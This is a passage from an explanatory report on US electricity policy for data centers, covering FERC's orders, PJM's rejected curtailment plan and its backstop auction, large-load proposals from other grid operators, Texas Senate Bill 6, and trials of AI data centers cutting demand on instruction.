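| Network service, 50 MW threshold | 350 MW | 400 MW |
| Firm contract demand | 100 MW | 100 MW |

At the July auction's price, capacity for the additional 250 MW would cost about $28 million a year, on top of higher transmission charges. The utility can avoid both costs by taking 100 MW of firm contract demand, but the data center then gives up its right to draw the other 300 MW, a right it could keep without paying under the old rule.

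Some industrial customers wanted a threshold of 200 MW or more, while Constellation thought even 50 MW was too high. FERC preferred 50 MW because PJM would then plan and buy capacity for more of the demand it might have to serve. The developer EDF Power Solutions warned that companies might build several small sites close together to stay under the threshold. FERC acknowledged the concern but kept the threshold, so whether companies can avoid it this way will depend largely on how strictly PJM defines a single electrical location.

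Customers that already used netting may continue until 18 December 2028. Those with a relevant contract in effect on 18 December 2025 may use netting until the contract ends, including any extensions it allows. The plant need not have been running by that date, and a construction contract may be enough. A data center that signed early could keep its advantage over a newer competitor for many years.

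Netting had also helped on-site plants avoid PJM's connection queue. Two clean-energy trade groups complained that plants above the threshold would now have to join the queue even if they never exported power. FERC dismissed the complaint as too late, but the zero-injection service it suggested in the show-cause order could solve much of the problem.

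## PJM's rejected plan to curtail data centers without new supply

FERC's June orders left data centers free to decline both own generation and curtailment. On 13 August 2026, PJM filed a plan with FERC that would have removed much of that freedom. A large new data center without enough new capacity would have had to cut its demand before other customers when the region ran short. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, largely because it would have let PJM decide which retail customers to curtail.

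PJM also proposed to buy new supply itself in a one-time "backstop" purchase. FERC accepted the main design of that purchase but put it on hold over who should pay.

### From connect-and-manage to the August filing

PJM opened a fast-track stakeholder process on large loads on 8 August 2025, which sent twelve competing packages of proposals to the board, according to Troutman Energy Report. In January 2026, the board paired the voluntary own-generation path with mandatory connect-and-manage (PJM, 2026). A data center without new generation could still connect, but when PJM would otherwise have to cut customers off, it would curtail that data center before calling on emergency demand response. A stricter rule would have made the data center wait to connect until the region had enough power plants.

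Data center companies wanted PJM to define how data centers could voluntarily bring their own generation. The Data Center Coalition's *Draft Issue Charge* (2026), which Amazon, Google and Meta co-sponsored, pointed out in March that PJM's governing documents had no framework for recognizing this generation in its markets and planning. So a company could pay for a new plant without knowing whether PJM would treat its data center as supplied.

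The board proposed the curtailment and backstop plans together in late July, as Howland reported in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (2026). By then the curtailment plan referred to "new capacity" instead of "new generation", and a data center could also obtain that capacity from storage, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. Connect-and-manage had become the Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS).

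IRAS would have been mandatory for new large loads without enough capacity, and its main purpose was to deal with a shortage of power plants. Despite its name, it differs from the interim network service, which a customer requests while it waits for transmission lines.

### Which data centers PJM would have covered

The plan would have applied to large loads, with a threshold of 50 MW, that started operating after 1 June 2027. It would also have covered later additions at smaller sites. For example, if a 30 MW site added 40 MW in 2028, the additional 40 MW would have counted as a new large load. The definition in PJM's filing (2026) seems to have left out additions at sites already above the threshold, which would have favored companies with large existing campuses.

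PJM also left out areas where utilities secure their own capacity outside the auction. Those utilities already have to find enough supply for their customers.

The tariff included a test, apparently of whether the region had enough capacity. If the region passed for three delivery years in a row, the 2027 cutoff for counting a load as new would move to the start of the next year the region failed. A data center that opened in 2028 could therefore have lost its "new" status without adding any supply of its own.

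### What counted as new capacity

The plan formally made the data center's supplier responsible for bringing new accredited capacity at least equal to the data center's peak demand. Otherwise, the load would be subject to early curtailment. This is slightly more capacity than PJM requires per megawatt of forecast peak across the region, but it suits a load as steady as a data center's.

PJM would have applied IRAS only to the part of a load that lacked new capacity. The table below shows the effect on a hypothetical 400 MW data center whose supplier contracts with a new combined-cycle gas plant elsewhere in the region. It uses PJM's 75% rating for such plants in 2029/2030.

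| New supply | Accredited capacity | Load subject to early cuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 MW | 400 MW |
| 300 MW plant | 225 MW | 175 MW |
| 300 MW plant and a 175 MW share of the backstop | 400 MW | 0 MW |
| 533 MW plant | 400 MW | 0 MW |

A share of the backstop purchase was the second way to leave the curtailable group. In either case, the megawatts had to be new. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter, reports that Google agreed in October to buy 890 MW from upgrades at 11 of Constellation's nuclear units and, separately, 2,700 MW from plants that Constellation already runs. The upgrades could plausibly have counted under PJM's rules, but the larger purchase would have added nothing to the region's supply.

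The contracted new capacity also had to clear one of PJM's capacity auctions, and the arrangement would not count for any earlier delivery year. With a deal like Google's, a data center might have stayed partly uncovered for years, since Constellation expects the first upgrade by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

PJM would have set the accredited value of the new capacity in the first delivery year of the arrangement. If that value then stayed fixed, the rule would have favored batteries, because PJM expects their rating to fall. About 702 MW of four-hour batteries would cover the 400 MW data center at the 2029/2030 rating of 57%. At the 30% rating PJM expects for 2032/2033, the same batteries would be worth only about 211 MW to the region. A fixed value helps a developer borrow money, but it leaves other customers with the risk that the data center's supply no longer matches its demand.

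### When PJM would have cut uncovered load

PJM could use IRAS in emergencies, when it expected real-time supply to fall short of required reserves or when power flow on critical lines was at risk of exceeding a limit beyond which cascading outages could occur. PJM's fact sheet, *A Reliability Framework for Rapid Large Load Growth* (2026), gives severe heat and cold as examples of such emergencies. IRAS would apply only in delivery years when new large loads without new capacity had left the region below its reliability requirement.

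The cuts would have worked as follows:

1. Before each delivery year, PJM would calculate the largest cut available in the region and in each utility's area, based on the new large loads there and the capacity they had brought.
2. As an emergency approached, PJM would tell the affected utilities how many megawatts to cut.
3. The utilities would apply the cut under state rules, and a data center could either reduce its use or switch to on-site backup power.
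4. If the region was still short, PJM would call on customers it pays to reduce demand. Ordinary customers would lose power only as a last resort.

Under the August filing, these cuts would have come before "pre-emergency" demand response, whereas in January the board had mentioned only emergency demand response. Data centers would therefore probably have had to act somewhat earlier, and more often, than the January decision suggested. PJM also proposed a compensation rate for the cuts and left utilities and states to work out how the payments would reach individual customers.

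PJM described IRAS as an "operational reliability resource" in a passage quoted by POWER Magazine. It would have started small, because PJM could have cut only load that connected after June 2027. The shortages in PJM's simulations average more than 5,000 MW, and IRAS could not have covered one of that size until several large campuses had connected without new capacity.

### Leaving uncovered data centers out of the auction

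PJM's plan would also have reduced the amount of capacity PJM buys. In each capacity auction, PJM uses a demand curve that sets how much it will buy at each price. From the 2029/2030 auction onward, PJM wanted to lower the quantity at every price by the amount of new large load without new capacity. A data center's load would be added back once the data center had its own capacity or a share of the backstop.

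This provision may have mattered more to household bills than the cuts. When supply is scarce, more data center demand raises the price of capacity for everyone. If PJM left out uncovered load, other customers would not compete with it for existing plants.

PJM could safely exclude a data center's demand from its capacity auction only if it could count on that data center to stop drawing power in a shortage. Without enforceable cuts, the auction would appear to meet its target while actual demand remained just as high.

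PJM's independent market monitor and state ratepayer advocates are seeking a similar result by asking to take data centers out of the forecast before the next auction. But removing a data center from the forecast doesn't stop it from drawing power, so their proposal would need some equivalent of IRAS if the data centers connected on time.

### PJM's defense of the plan

PJM knew that state authority would be the main legal problem. It called the plan "cooperative federalism" and argued that the plan fell within FERC's authority over transmission and wholesale sales. PJM would only tell each utility how many megawatts to cut. States and utilities would decide how to divide the cut among retail customers and how to recover the costs. PJM also expected to help develop model retail tariffs that states could adopt.

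That division gave states less choice than PJM implied. In a late-July summary of the plan, PJM (2026) wrote that utilities and transmission owners "must implement" IRAS for new large loads without their own capacity or backstop credit. PJM would define those loads and calculate the cut from them. States could choose the method, but the plan assumed that new data centers would be the customers to lose power.

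PJM also expected to be accused of discriminating against newcomers. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination, which means treating customers differently without a good reason. PJM argued that new large loads were a separate class because their growth was causing the shortage, and that each one could avoid the cuts by bringing capacity. It added that the service would apply only in years with a shortage.

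This argument supports singling out data centers better than it supports the rule's cutoff date. Data centers account for nearly all of the growth that PJM's board forecast, so a rule aimed at them is not arbitrary. But a 400 MW data center that opened in May 2027 would add as much to a winter shortage as one that opened in July, and only the July one would have been subject to early cuts.

PJM's other main argument relied on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. By July 2026, 23 governors and 282 utilities, cooperatives and data center companies had joined it. The 38 data center companies included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and to pay its full cost. PJM presented its capacity rule as a way to carry out that promise. However, the companies had not promised to be the first customers cut off if the new supply arrived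 late.

PJM's plan was also close to the governors' January principles, though the principles did not call for compulsory curtailment. Utilities were in the least comfortable position because they would have had to carry out PJM's instructions, arrange compensation and answer to state regulators for the results.

### FERC's order of 9 October

| Part of the plan | FERC's decision |
|---|---|
| Definition of a large load, at 50 MW | Accepted |
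| Registry of large loads | Accepted, from 12 October 2026 |
| IRAS, with early cuts for uncovered load | Rejected |
| Rules for bringing new capacity | Rejected |
| Exclusion of uncovered load from the auction's demand curve | Rejected |

Both Gayed and Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) report that FERC kept only the two smaller pieces. FERC could do so because PJM had agreed in advance to let it separate parts of the filing.

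FERC rejected the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). Howland describes the second ground more tentatively than the first.

On jurisdiction, FERC wrote that several provisions "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", which are mostly retail customers. According to Gayed, FERC also objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The commissioners relied on the Federal Power Act, which gives FERC authority over wholesale sales and "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale'", most notably retail sales, as quoted from The Hill in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

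Gayed goes further and reads the ruling as a judgment that curtailment cannot solve a shortage. The passages Gayed quotes don't support this, because they concern who may order the cuts, not whether cuts would work. A state could in principle adopt almost the same rule for its own retail customers.

State rules would be harder to coordinate, though. Power plants in PJM serve the whole region, so if Ohio required uncovered data centers to curtail and Pennsylvania did not, Ohio's cuts would help keep Pennsylvania's data centers running. Developers might also prefer to build in the state without the rule. A regional rule would have avoided both problems, which is the best practical argument for PJM's approach.

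The registry will still be useful. PJM wanted it partly to identify loads for IRAS, but also to show its operators where large loads are and which have on-site backup. It had broad support among PJM's stakeholders. Its accuracy will depend on what utilities and other companies report.

### How the ruling fits with the June request for flexible services

In June, FERC asked PJM for new ways to limit how much power data centers draw, and in October it rejected a plan to do that. The two decisions are consistent if the main issue is who accepts the limit.

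FERC's June order requested services that customers could choose through their utility or supplier. In that order, FERC claimed authority over transmission service "to Eligible Customers on behalf of large loads", as quoted in Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*. IRAS would instead have applied by default, and FERC concluded that IRAS placed duties on the retail customers themselves.

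FERC probably did not reject IRAS because it would have curtailed data centers before paid demand response. Less than four months earlier, FERC had approved curtailing interim and non-firm customers at co-located sites before paid demand response too.

PJM had compared IRAS to SPP's conditional service, which also curtails data centers until they have enough supply. But SPP's customers already had a duty to secure generation, and the conditional service relaxed it. PJM buys capacity for most customers, so it had to create a new obligation before it could offer relief from it, and FERC rejected that obligation.

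FERC's June suggestion of remote-disconnect equipment, even for large loads with firm service, is harder to reconcile with the October ruling. Such a rule would be easier to defend because it would be a condition of transmission service and apply to all large loads above the threshold, but it would still determine which retail customers lose power. If PJM proposes it, FERC will have to explain why it can accept this requirement after rejecting one that would have forced some customers to be curtailed first.

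PJM may file a revised plan. The simplest legal fix would be to make IRAS optional and offer something in return, such as earlier connection or lower capacity charges. That would fit the June request but would protect the region less, because the data centers that least want to be curtailed would not sign up. PJM's November filing addressed a different matter, a single one-year review of large loads and power plants (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

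### The backstop purchase

The backstop would add supply instead of restricting demand. PJM would hold a one-time auction for new capacity, outside its regular auctions, and charge the cost to suppliers. It planned to accept offers from 30 September to 21 October 2026. Its first target was about 6,800 MW, the shortfall in the July auction.

On 29 September, the day before that window was due to open, FERC accepted the core design but suspended it until 28 February 2027. It also ordered written arguments on how to divide the cost. Howland reported that PJM then postponed the purchase and that FERC's chairman called the situation a "mess".

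FERC found the price limit reasonable. Winning offers could average up to $555 per MW per day, compared with the $325 cap in the regular auction. Gayed notes that a simulation of the July auction without its cap gave almost the same price, $554.72. The higher limit is therefore close to what the market might have paid, but it would apply only to new capacity.

At $555 per MW-day, a purchase of 6,800 MW would cost up to about $1.4 billion a year. If the contracts ran for 15 years, as the governors had asked, the total would be nearly $21 billion. If a data center closed or never opened, someone would still have to pay for the plants built for it.

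PJM bills suppliers, not the data centers they serve, so the backstop is limited by the same division between federal and state authority as the curtailment plan. PJM acknowledged that the backstop's success would depend on states protecting other retail customers from the costs (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). PJM still has a stronger legal basis for charging suppliers than for choosing which of their customers to curtail.

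The Energy Department intervened in October to support FERC's call for changes. Its *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges an early purchase that makes large users pay for new generation and uses accurate demand information. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) reports that the department also suggested continuously tracking whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The new registry could supply some of that information.

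PJM filed an amended plan on 29 October. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) lists changes to how PJM would allocate the cost, what credit suppliers must have, and what they would owe if they left. These terms determine who bears the loss when a supplier fails or a data center disappears. Howland reported that the consulting firm ICF thought the new version reduced the risk to utilities.

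The utilities' lower forecasts may have reduced the amount that PJM needs to buy by more than 90%, to Jefferies' estimate of 630 MW. Under PJM's formula for 2028/2029, a reduction of that size corresponds to about 6,600 MW less peak demand. At the price limit, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year.

A smaller purchase would protect customers from paying for unneeded plants, but it would leave less reserve if the utilities have cut their forecasts too far. PJM told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, so the longer-term shortage could remain even if the 2028/2029 target is low. PJM will recalculate the amount before it buys.

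PJM wants to begin the purchase on 1 March 2027, the day after FERC's suspension ends and 15 months before the 2028/2029 delivery year starts. Upgrades to existing plants and some batteries might be ready by then, but a large gas plant that starts construction after the auction almost certainly would not be. With IRAS rejected, PJM also has no rule for curtailing uncovered data centers first while those plants are under construction.

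## Rules proposed by the grid operators and the mandatory rule in Texas

In November 2026, all six grid operators responded to FERC's June orders by proposing new rules instead of just defending their existing tariffs. New England's plan comes closest to "bring your own power or cut demand", because a data center there would need new supply to get firm service and would otherwise have to accept curtailment. PJM's plan relies on services that customers choose. Texas made some curtailment mandatory in 2025, but its law doesn't require data centers to bring their own power plants.

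### Six filings in one week

New England's grid operator filed on 13 November, and PJM, MISO and the New York and California operators filed on 16 November. SPP filed a three-part package on 18 and 19 November, which is why *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) counted only five responses. SPP met its deadline, which FERC had extended to 20 November, while the other five had an extension to 16 November, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

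All six grid operators filed under section 205, and FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing. Its first decisions could therefore come in mid-January 2027, unless it asks for more information or an operator has requested a later date.

PJM, SPP and New England set their main threshold for a large load at 50 MW, and MISO counts loads above 50 MW. The plans differ much more in what triggers curtailment and how new supply counts. The prices below are from Gayed, who cites an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

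| Grid operator | Trigger for cutting non-firm load | Role of new supply |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | PJM's instruction, with five minutes to comply | Joint 12-month study of loads and plants |
| MISO | Price of $100 per MWh | Joint 120-day study, proposed separately in October |
| SPP | Price of $25 per MWh | Existing fast study for plants near the load |
| New York | Price of $200 per MWh | Planned study process for plants that serve large loads |
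| New England | Local price above $250 per MWh | Required for firm service |
| California | No set price | Suppliers' existing duty to secure capacity |

### How a price can trigger curtailment

Grid operators calculate a separate energy price for each part of their network, usually every five minutes. The price reflects the cost of delivering one more megawatt-hour to that place. If the lines into a town are full, the operator has to run more expensive plants on the town's side, and the price rises only there. If the whole region is short of generation, the price rises everywhere. A price trigger can therefore respond to a shortage of either transmission or generation.

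The operator treats the data center somewhat like a power plant that it can turn down. When the price passes the trigger, the operator's dispatch instructions reduce the data center's demand. In New England, the reduction could cover all or part of the load. Data centers can't avoid the reduction by offering to pay more, though many would probably prefer to.

A price trigger also makes the risk of curtailment easier to estimate. Developers complained that they could not predict how often PJM would curtail non-firm customers. With a price trigger, a developer can count the hours when past prices near its site were above the limit. New England's operator has done this for its region and found that prices pass $250 in only about 1% of hours, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026).

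A 200 MW data center that shut down completely for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, would lose about 17,500 MWh, which is 1% of its yearly use. That matches the loss in the Duke study's 1% case, but the hours may be less evenly spread. In New England, cold weather can make gas scarce and expensive for days, so a data center might have to shut down for most of those 88 hours in a few long stretches.

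Past prices may also be a poor guide once many data centers have connected, because their demand pushes prices up. A high price doesn't always mean a shortage, since power can cost more than $250 when fuel is expensive, even if the region has spare plants. Curtailing data centers in those hours would mainly hold down prices for other customers.

The four triggers are hard to compare because normal prices differ between regions. SPP's $25 trigger is especially hard to interpret. If it refers to the full energy price, a data center could face cuts for a large share of the year, because wholesale power often costs more than that on an ordinary day. It may instead refer to something narrower, such as the cost of congestion on particular lines.

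### New England would tie firm service to new capacity

New England's plan covers commercial and industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected above 60 kilovolts. They could choose between three services:

- Firm service would start only after all network upgrades were complete and the customer had designated new capacity to serve its load.
- Interim service would last for seven years or until the upgrades were in service, whichever was longer.
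- Non-firm contract demand service would have no such requirement for new capacity, but the load would remain subject to the price trigger.

The same $250 trigger would apply to interim customers. A data center could therefore open without new supply but would need it to become a firm customer. PJM's interim service, by contrast, converts to firm service as soon as the lines are ready.

ISO New England would leave interim and non-firm loads out of its installed capacity requirement, the amount of capacity it secures for the region. Other customers would not have to pay for reserves to serve a load that the operator can cut. In July, its *Update on ISO-NE compliance with FERC large and co-located loads order* (2026) had already said the operator expected to recommend "bring your own generation" and to stop buying capacity for these loads through the regional market. By November, the requirement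 had become "bring your own new capacity".

The plan also bars large loads from netting, so a 400 MW data center with a 300 MW on-site plant would count as 400 MW of demand. Under PJM's 50 MW allowance, it would count as 350 MW. The plant could presumably still help the data center qualify for firm service, but as new capacity rather than as a reduction in demand.

New England's rule is similar to the PJM plan that FERC rejected in October, partly for intruding on state authority, as Howland reported. New England has a better argument that its rule respects state authority, because the rule applies to only one of three transmission services customers can choose, while PJM's curtailment would have applied by default.

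FERC may still question whether a grid operator can withhold firm service until a customer brings capacity. In December 2025, it refused to let PJM's interim service continue until the region had enough generation. But it accepted SPP's conditional service. New England's plan is closer to SPP's than to PJM's, although SPP's suppliers already had a duty to find generation.

The application and study process would start on 1 June 2027. ISO New England expects to file the detailed rules for new capacity later in 2027, after more discussion with the region's companies and states. Those rules must specify how to accredit the new capacity and what happens if a plant is late. Until then, a developer can estimate the cost of being curtailed in New England much better than the cost of avoiding curtailment.

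The delay does little immediate harm because New England has few large data centers so far. The region can set its conditions before most developers have chosen sites or signed contracts, whereas PJM had to write its rules with tens of gigawatts of data center demand already in its forecast.

### PJM would open its flexible services to more data centers

PJM's co-location rules exclude data centers without a generator, which is one of the rules' main gaps. PJM's filing addresses this by proposing to offer all three services to any qualifying large load, as Gayed describes. Industrial customers had asked for this in the co-location case.

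Flexible service remains voluntary, and a data center can still ask for ordinary network service and wait for any upgrades. If it takes a flexible service, it must be able to reduce its use within five minutes of PJM's instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one missed instruction and end it after a second. The co-location rules apply the 120-day suspension to a malfunction of the control equipment, so the proposal could be stricter for a customer whose equipment works but whose staff respond too slowly.

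A suspension could be far more damaging for a data center without its own plant. The data center in the earlier example, with 400 MW of demand and a 300 MW plant, could keep most of its equipment running for those four months. Without the plant, it could lose all its power except what its backup generators could provide. The services are therefore less useful to data centers without their own plants, even though they are open to everyone.

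Under the proposal, if a data center with no new supply chooses network service and PJM grants it, PJM must treat the data center like any other firm customer in a shortage. The proposal therefore does not restore the mandatory curtailment that FERC rejected.

### PJM's one-year joint study

PJM also wants to study large loads and power plants together in a single 12-month cycle, which it calls the Fast Energization Process. Gayed estimates that this is about half the length of the current process. A reliable one-year study would be a great improvement for a developer that has been waiting since 2021 to connect a plant.

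A joint study can find savings in network upgrades that PJM misses when it studies a plant without the data center next to it. PJM can also see where several data centers and plants could share one new line.

The disadvantage is that each project's study result depends on more of the other projects. If a data center withdraws, the output of the plant meant to serve it has to go somewhere else, and PJM may have to study that plant again. If the plant withdraws, the data center may need lines that the first study left out. Late withdrawals already disrupt PJM's plant studies, and data center developers often pursue several sites at once.

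Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, calls the proposal a "mega queue" that would slow new plants and new customers. Miller directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents the kind of customers that would have to use the process. The objection is strongest for data centers because PJM has no queue for loads today. In June, FERC suggested that studies of large loads take no more than 60 to 90 days, and a 12-month cycle is at least four times as long.

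A year may still be acceptable to a data center that also needs a new plant, since the data center takes about two years to build. A year is harder to justify for a data center that needs only a small local upgrade or is willing to be curtailed. A separate, shorter path for those customers would answer much of Miller's criticism.

### MISO's 120-day study for loads with new plants

On 2 October 2026, six weeks before its main filing, MISO proposed a faster process for studying large loads together with the new generation that will supply them. Howland (2026), in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*, reports that the study would take 120 days and cover loads larger than 200 MW. The load and the plant would have to be in the same local resource zone, which is usually a single state.

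The zone rule is much looser than the one in SPP's HILLGA process, which requires the generator and the load to be within two substations of each other. Suppose a utility plans a 500 MW data center on one side of a state and a gas plant 100 miles away on the other. HILLGA would not accept the pair, but MISO could study them together. The result might be less favorable, because the power would cross much more of the network and MISO could not treat the two as sharing a substation.

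Keeping the plant and the data center in one zone still helps with resource adequacy. MISO checks whether each zone has enough local capacity on top of what it can import. A plant in the data center's zone counts toward that local requirement, while a plant several states away might be unable to deliver its power when the zone runs short. The rule therefore addresses regional and zonal generation shortages better than it does an overloaded line near the data center.

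The 200 MW minimum keeps the number of studies manageable but excludes many data centers. A 150 MW data center with a new plant would have to use MISO's other processes, even if the two together would need few upgrades. The minimum may also encourage developers to enlarge a project to qualify, which would be bad in a region where supply is a concern.

The smaller project would still face MISO's operating rules. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) describes two categories. A large load is one above 50 MW, and a "computational load" is a large load with at least 25 MW of demand from information technology equipment. A 60 MW factory with a small server room would be only a large load, while a 60 MW data center with 45 MW of servers would also be a computational load. MISO can therefore apply some requirements to data centers but not to factories.

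### Regions where suppliers already have to find capacity

"Bring your own power" would add less in SPP and California than in PJM, because rules there already require suppliers to secure enough capacity for their customers. A new data center automatically increases its supplier's obligation. The supplier can build a plant, contract with an existing
one or arrange for customers to use less power, and regulators decide how much of the cost the data center pays.

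SPP's earlier reforms, CHILLS and HILLGA, give the supplier more time and a faster way to connect a plant. A data center can use both by starting on non-firm service while its supplier builds the plant.

California's plan has no set curtailment price, and the state's grid operator doesn't sell the firm and non-firm transmission services that the other operators are adapting. A state program requires most retail suppliers to show in advance that they have enough capacity, including for the data centers they serve.

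New York, like PJM, relies on a capacity market. FERC's order asked NYISO, the state's grid operator, for a process to study plants near large loads. NYISO (2026) repeated FERC's example of a load no more than two substations from its plant. Such a process could help a data center's plant connect sooner, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to build the plant.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas can make rules that PJM can't, because most of its grid is separate from the rest of the country. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates this grid, which serves about 90% of the state's demand but not the areas in SPP, in MISO or around El Paso. Power sold within it generally does not count as interstate commerce, so the state, not FERC, regulates transmission rates and the wholesale market as well as retail service. Texas therefore avoids the division of authority that defeated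 PJM's curtailment plan.

Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies mainly to sites with at least 75 MW of demand. The state's Public Utility Commission may set a lower threshold for its connection standards. The law gives ERCOT and the utilities several ways to reduce a data center's draw:

| Measure | Loads covered | When it applies | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
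| Disconnection | At least 75 MW, connected after 31 December 2025 | When utilities are cutting off customers to save the grid | Yes |
| Backup power or curtailment | Large loads with substantial on-site backup | In an energy emergency, after reasonable notice | Yes |
| Paid demand reduction | At least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | No |
| Conditions on co-location | New large loads that share a site with an existing plant | As the commission decides | Yes, if the commission sets them |

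For the first measure, each utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment in place before the load connects. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. The utility must also try to coordinate the shutdown with the customer, which matters because a sudden loss of power can damage equipment.

For example, a 400 MW data center might connect in 2027 with 250 MW of backup generators. The day before a severe freeze, ERCOT could call on the data center to reduce demand if it had signed up for the paid service. If it hadn't, and the freeze led to an emergency, ERCOT could have the utility require the data center to run its generators or cut its load. Running all the generators would reduce its draw from the grid to 150 MW. If ERCOT then had to order outages across the state, the utility could disconnect the remaining 150 MW.

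The mandatory disconnection comes later than PJM's rejected curtailment would have. It applies when utilities are already shedding load, so it limits how many homes lose power but doesn't prevent the emergency. The requirement to use backup power should help more because it can take effect before load shedding starts.

Texas doesn't exempt a data center from these measures for bringing an equal amount of new capacity. ERCOT has no capacity market, and investors build plants there mainly for the revenue they expect from selling energy. The data center's supplier has no regional capacity requirement to meet, and a new plant has no accredited value to count toward one.

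The law indirectly favors new plants. If a new large load would share a site with a plant that was already operating independently in September 2025, the plant's owner needs the commission's approval. ERCOT first studies what the grid would lose. The commission can then refuse, or require the data center to cut its demand in emergencies so that the plant can supply other customers. If it doesn't decide within 180 days, the arrangement goes ahead. A new plant built with the data center avoids this review because the grid has never relied on it.

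Much of the law takes effect only through state rules. The commission divided the task into separate proceedings, including ones on connection standards, co-location, demand forecasts and the paid service. The statute doesn't say how many minutes or hours of notice are "reasonable" before a data center must switch to backup power. The length of notice could determine whether the data center has time to start its generators and move computing work elsewhere. Utilities' disconnection procedures matter just as much, since a data center with several buildings would want to choose which to shut down first.

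### What other states can require

States without a separate grid can't rewrite the transmission tariff, but they can set conditions on retail service. A regulator can require a data center to sign a long contract, post collateral, pay a minimum bill or accept curtailment in return for a lower rate. Where the local utility owns power plants, the regulator can also make the data center help pay for new ones.

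For example, Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a new rate class in November 2025 for Dominion customers with demand of 25 MW or more, effective January 2027. These customers must commit for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60% of the generation capacity. A data center that contracts for 100 MW but uses only 40 MW would still pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation.

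The minimum payments protect other customers if a data center closes or never reaches its planned size. They also reduce what a data center can save by cutting its demand or building its own plant after it signs a contract. If it lowers its billed demand from 100 MW to 50 MW, its minimum generation charge falls by no more than 40% and its wires charge by no more than 15%. A developer planning to use its own generation should therefore decide how much demand to contract for before it signs.

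Virginia's rule makes data centers pay for capacity but doesn't require them to build it or to switch off in a shortage. A state could add either requirement, although a rule on supply would be more complicated where the local utility only delivers power and customers buy energy from competing companies.

Some costs of serving data centers also fall under agreements that FERC approves. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) gives the example of a November 2025 agreement on transmission payments between the Pennsylvania utility PECO and Amazon's data center business. Such agreements can protect other customers from paying for unused lines, but the market and the states still determine the region's supply of power plants.

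## How a data center cuts its demand on instruction

PJM's flexible services, New England's price trigger and the Texas emergency rules all require a data center to draw less power when an operator tells it to. The data center can switch to batteries or backup generators, or it can do less computing. Trials since 2025 have shown that software can cut the power use of a small group of AI processors by a quarter or more within minutes and keep it down for hours. The largest group with published results drew 130 kW, and a 400 MW data center draws roughly 3,000 times as much.

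### From the signal to the meter

PJM already pays some customers to reduce demand when instructed, and its instructions on 3 July 2026 are a good guide to what a data center would face. PJM groups these customers by how much warning they need. According to PJM (2026), it notified the one-hour and two-hour customers at 11 a.m., so they had to cut demand by noon and 1 p.m. respectively. It notified the 30-minute customers at 1 p.m. It released all three groups at 9 p.m., so the one-hour customers had to keep their demand down for nine hours. PJM had issued a similar instruction the day before.

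PJM made such calls on nine days in 2026 up to 15 October, compared with eight days in the decade from 2015 to 2024, according to EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026).

Suppose a 400 MW data center has agreed to cut 100 MW on one hour's notice and gets the 11 a.m. call:

1. **Notice, 11:00.** The instruction reaches the data center's control software through its utility or the company that manages its participation. It gives the size of the cut, the start time and, if PJM knows it, the end time.
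2. **Choice of jobs, 11:00 to 11:45.** The software ranks the jobs that are running by priority and estimates how much power each would save if it slowed down or stopped.
3. **Reduction, 11:45 to 12:00.** The software lowers demand from 400 to 300 MW in small steps, by a little under 7 MW per minute.
4. **Holding, 12:00 to 21:00.** Jobs finish and new ones start all afternoon, so the software has to keep adjusting to stay at 300 MW.
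5. **Return, from 21:00.** Work resumes gradually. If every job restarted at once, demand could jump above its earlier level, which engineers call "snap back".
6. **Verification, afterward.** PJM compares the meter readings with what the data center promised.

A promise to stay at or below a fixed limit, such as 300 MW, is simple to verify from the meter. Verifying a 100 MW reduction is harder because someone has to estimate what the site would have used otherwise. A data center's steady demand makes that estimate easier than it is for an air-conditioned office building, but a new campus that adds servers every week has no stable level to compare with. PJM's figure of about 5,037 MW for the 3 July cut is what the companies managing the customers expected to deliver, and the meter data come later.

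### The Phoenix trial

In May 2025 Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose, tested the whole sequence at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The test used a cluster of 256 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. According to *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025), the local utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25% from its average, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up.

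The cluster met those terms on 1 May and 3 May, each time during the peak hours of one of two local utilities. In a re-enactment of a California emergency from August 2020, it cut demand by 15% and then by a further 10%. Emerald AI ran 212 jobs across 33 experiments of three to six hours each, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

The labels are the core of the method. They sort jobs by how much average speed the user will give up over a period of three to six hours:

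| Label | Largest loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
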